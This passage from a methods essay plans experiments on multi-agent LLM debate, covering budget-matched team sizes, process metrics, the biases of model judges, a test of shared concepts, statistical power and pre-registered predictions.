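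A better method is to keep five rounds and give every team 30 exchanges per round, with opponents assigned at random. Each agent then makes 15 challenges per round in a team of two, 10 in a team of three, 6 in a team of five and 3 in a team of ten. Every debate has 150 exchanges, so a larger team can't win by having more exchanges.

Each agent in a larger team faces less criticism under this rule. A second version could give every agent ten challenges per round, whatever the team size. If larger teams do better only in that version, the benefit may come from the extra exchanges.

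### Measuring the debate as well as the result

On questions with an answer key, the main measure is the accuracy of the team's final answer, but it also helps to record how the team reached it. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) sorts teams into four states: all agents are right, all agree on a wrong answer, they disagree and at least one is right, or they disagree and all are wrong. Adding agents should make it more common for at least one to be right, and a useful exchange should then move the team from disagreement to the correct answer. If at least one agent is right more often but the exchange doesn't move the team to the correct answer, the extra agents are supplying right answers that the team doesn't adopt.

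On contested questions, Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, offer ways to measure the process. The researchers, all at Virginia Tech, ran debates about politics and city planning with GPT-4o, Qwen-2.5-14B and Gemini-1.5-Pro, which are now old models. In each round, agents gave a stance from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and another model rated their reasoning from 0 to 1. The study has four process measures:

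- **Engagement** is the average change in stance per round, with each change multiplied by the rating of the agent's reasoning.
- **Responsiveness** measures how often agents move closer to the average stance of the others, again weighted by reasoning.
- **Influence asymmetry** measures whether one agent dominates. An agent gains influence when another moves towards its previous stance. The score is 0 if all agents have equal influence and 1 if one agent has all of it.
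- **Balance** measures whether agents converge gradually.

The formula for balance is

(1 − largest fall in one round / total fall) × (1 − reversals / (T − 2)),

where the falls are in the spread of the agents' stances, a reversal is a switch between converging and diverging, and T is the number of rounds. If the spread falls from 1.6 to 0 in four equal steps, balance is 0.75. If it falls to 0 in a single step, balance is 0.

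To check the measures, Pitre and colleagues sabotaged debates. Telling agents never to change position cut engagement by 81%, and adding a dominant agent cut the evenness of influence by 83%. Each measure fell most when the researchers disrupted the property it was meant to measure.

They also asked people which of two debates was better, using 60 pairs for each subject. The average of the four measures matched people's choices 70% to 75% of the time, compared with 56% to 63% for a model judge. With 60 pairs, each figure has a standard error of about six percentage points. The instructions included considering engagement, responsiveness and fairness of influence, so the result shows that the measures track those properties, but not that debates with high scores contain better arguments.

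A test on 100 MMLU-Pro questions has a similar problem. When most agents started wrong, debates with high process scores ended with the right answer 74% of the time, compared with 40% for those with low scores. But agents must usually change their answers to recover from a wrong majority, and two of the measures give higher scores when agents change their answers.

The formulas can also give bad debates high scores. Suppose an agent has a stance of 1 and the other four have stances of 2, 2, 2 and −2, which average 1. If the agent at −2 makes an excellent argument and the first agent moves to −1, the first agent has moved away from the average, so its responsiveness score for that round is zero. An agent that follows the majority for a plausible reason scores well. As written, the balance formula also gives a perfect score to a debate in which no agent changes its stance.

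Comparing teams of different sizes is harder still. The evenness of influence rose from 0.66 with three agents to 0.84 with seven, which Pitre and colleagues interpret as less domination. Some of that increase could be automatic, because seven agents on a five-point scale must share some stances, and when another agent moves towards a shared stance, everyone who holds it gets credit. The irrelevant-text control would show how much is automatic, because its agents can't influence each other and any measured influence is coincidence.

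These measures can help explain why a debate failed, but they shouldn't be used to choose the best debate. Experts need to do that by judging the soundness of the arguments, the range of positions and the reasons for revisions. To judge a revision, an expert would read the old claim, the objection and the new claim together.

### Who should judge the arguments

Experts can't be blind to the belief format if they see one position as a graph and another as an essay. A separate model should therefore rewrite every final position as plain prose of about the same length, and the researchers should check a sample of the rewrites for lost or added arguments.

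Asking experts which of two positions is better is probably more reliable than asking them to score each one. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people rated answers about human rights cases on a five-point scale. They barely agreed on scores for comprehensiveness (α = 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), but all three ranked the systems in the same order.

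Model judges would be far cheaper than human raters, but in the same study their agreement with each other was clearly not evidence that they were right. Three model judges agreed much more (α = 0.41) than the people did, yet their scores had correlations of only 0.16 to 0.33 with the average human score. Some of the gap may come from noise in the human ratings. When three raters agree as little as these did, even a perfect judge would have a correlation of only about 0.5 with their average, though that is still higher than the model judges' correlations.

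Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 model judges and found that a judge can be both consistent and biased. Qwen 3 8B almost always repeated its verdict when given the same pair of answers again, with a reliability of 0.992. But when every pair appeared in both orders, it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, instead of the 50% expected from an unbiased judge. This position bias was under one percentage point for Claude Opus 4.6 and about eight for GPT-5.4. Longer answers had almost no advantage with any judge under the one set of instructions tested.

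The study recommends reporting Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If a judge agrees with people 85% of the time and chance would produce 50% agreement, kappa is 0.70. On questions with objectively correct answers, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.875 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.841. On human preferences between chatbot answers, no judge exceeded 0.511, although raw agreement was as high as 85%. Chance agreement, Norman and colleagues' explanation for that gap, can't account for all of it, because 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78 if three verdicts were equally common. Ties probably explain much of the gap, because the raw figure leaves out pairs that people called ties, while kappa seems to include them. The preference result is still more relevant to debates about free will, which have no objectively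 correct answer.

Model judges do better on narrow tasks with clear rules. In *SciIntBench* (2026), two model judges decided whether responses complied with research integrity norms. They agreed in 96.3% of about 20,500 cases, with a kappa of 0.942. Three people who labeled 1,000 of the responses also agreed closely with each other. Models could therefore split transcripts into separate claims and match duplicates, while experts judge relevance and soundness.

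Any model judge should first pass a test on text written by models, because every text in a debate experiment comes from a model. In *BenGER* (2026), a study of German legal reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini met the standard for replacing a human reviewer on solutions written by people but failed on solutions written by models. This finding is tentative because the study had only a few reviewers.

The analysis should also use at least two judges, all from developers whose models aren't on the teams, because results can depend on the choice of judge (*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, 2026). Researchers should keep every response and verdict, since that paper's own debate experiment suffered from missing raw outputs.

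### Testing for shared concepts

The shared-concepts hypothesis needs its own test, in which researchers give agents distinctions they don't normally use. This test should focus on the agents' arguments. *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026) observes that most research on debate evaluates the final answer or verdict, and that much less of it follows the arguments.

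To identify in advance what the agents' usual framing leaves out, a panel of specialists lists distinctions that bear on each contested question. The researchers then collect 100 separate answers from each model and keep only the distinctions that appear in none of them. If a distinction is missing from all 100 of a model's answers, the model probably uses it less than 3% of the time.

Teams then debate under five conditions:

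- No agent receives extra material.
- One agent receives the outside distinctions.
- All agents receive the outside distinctions.
- All agents receive an equally long list of distinctions they already use.
- All agents receive a general instruction to look for unusual ways of framing the question.

Afterwards, a model splits each debate into separate considerations and merges duplicates. The researchers remove any that appeared in the earlier answers or restate the supplied material. A second panel then judges which of the remaining considerations are relevant, without knowing which condition they came from. Mixing in considerations written by people would make it harder for the panel to guess the condition from unusual vocabulary.

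Suppose the agents are told that freedom comes in degrees. They get no credit for repeating this, but they do get credit for asking whether punishment should depend on how free a person was, if no earlier answer raised that question and the experts consider it relevant.

If the agents are limited mainly by the concepts they share, giving outside distinctions to three agents should produce more new considerations than adding seven agents without those distinctions. Familiar distinctions should have little effect. If they also help, the benefit could come from having more material to discuss. If the general instruction works as well as the outside distinctions, the agents already had the concepts but weren't using them.

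The condition with one informed agent tests whether debate spreads a concept. Besides counting new considerations, the researchers should check whether the other agents build on the distinction in their own arguments, since the informed agent could produce all the new considerations itself. If the others don't build on it, but teams in which every agent receives it do well, the problem lies in passing concepts between agents.

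### How many questions the experiment needs

Suppose one method gets 80% of questions right and another gets 83%. An experiment with 80% power has an 80% chance of detecting this difference, under a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is none. If the two methods answer different questions, each needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.83 × 0.17) / 0.03² ≈ 2,600 questions.

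The comparison requires far fewer questions if both methods answer the same ones. A paired test, such as McNemar's, uses only the questions that one method gets right and the other gets wrong, because the rest don't help to tell the methods apart. If the methods differ in this way on 10% of the questions, a total of about 870 is enough. Of the 87 on which they differ, the better method should get about 57 right and the other about 30.

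The number depends on how often the methods differ and on the size of the gain.

| Share of questions on which the methods differ | Questions to detect 3 points | Questions to detect 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 430 | 3,900 |
| 10% | 870 | 7,850 |
| 20% | 1,740 | 15,700 |

In Hao and colleagues' experiment, debate and reconsidering alone led to opposite results on 214 of 4,900 questions, or 4.4%. Methods with less in common would differ more often. The column for one point matters because an extra agent has usually added only about one point. An experiment with 870 questions could detect a large benefit from going from two agents to ten, but probably not the benefit of a single extra agent.

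*Think More or Read More?* shows how easily noise can be mistaken for a real difference between methods. Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of its 980 comparisons, but by a paired test, voting was clearly better in only 57% and debate in 0.5%. The remaining 42.5% showed no clear difference.

Testing many pairs of cells also produces false alarms, so the researchers should name a few main comparisons in advance. For four comparisons, Holm's correction requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.0125, the next below 0.0167, then 0.025 and 0.05. The paired test needs about 1,240 questions to keep 80% power at the strictest threshold, so the cost estimate assumed 1,250. Testing whether belief structure helps large teams more than small ones takes roughly twice as many questions, because it compares two differences that each contain noise.

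Running the same question again doesn't replace adding questions. Repeated runs show how much the result varies on that question, but not whether it holds for others. If K topics have m runs each, the variance of the average effect is

(variance between topics) / K + (variance between runs) / (K × m).

Suppose a method's benefit has a standard deviation of 10 points between topics and 10 points between runs on the same topic. Ten runs on one topic estimate the average benefit across topics with a standard error of 10.5 points, and a thousand runs would only reduce it to 10. One run on each of ten topics reduces the standard error to 4.5 points. CHAL's ten debates on free will therefore provide little evidence about other questions.

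If experts prefer one method's debates on 60% of contested questions, a study needs about 190 questions to detect the preference. With three experts per question, one comparison requires almost 600 judgments, so judging all 27 cells would take too much of the experts' time. They could instead make two comparisons, two agents against ten and the graph against free text of equal length, and leave most of their time for the test of shared concepts.

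### Which results would favor each hypothesis

The researchers should publish their predictions before running the experiment. The table gives the main ones.

| Hypothesis | Questions with an answer key | Contested questions | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More agents improve debate | Debate's lead over voting and self-revision on the same budget grows with team size | With equal exchanges, experts prefer the arguments of larger teams or find more relevant considerations in them | The lead doesn't grow, or pooling separate answers works as well |
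| Linked beliefs improve debate | Graphs beat both lists and free text of equal length | Experts judge more revisions justified and more arguments sound | Graphs do no better than free text of equal length |
| Shared concepts limit debate | No clear prediction | New considerations level off as agents are added, then increase with outside distinctions | Familiar distinctions work as well, or more copies keep adding relevant considerations |

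Some mixed results would also be informative. If larger teams improve only when they mix models, the benefit comes from differences between the models rather than the number of agents. If lists do as well as graphs and both beat free text, itemizing beliefs helps but linking them doesn't. If graphs make revisions easier to trace but no better justified, they haven't improved the debate, though they may still be worth using for auditing.

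A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't by itself count against a hypothesis. With 1,250 paired questions and two methods that differ on 10% of them, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.8 points either side of the estimate. A tie would therefore rule out a three-point gain but not a one-point gain.
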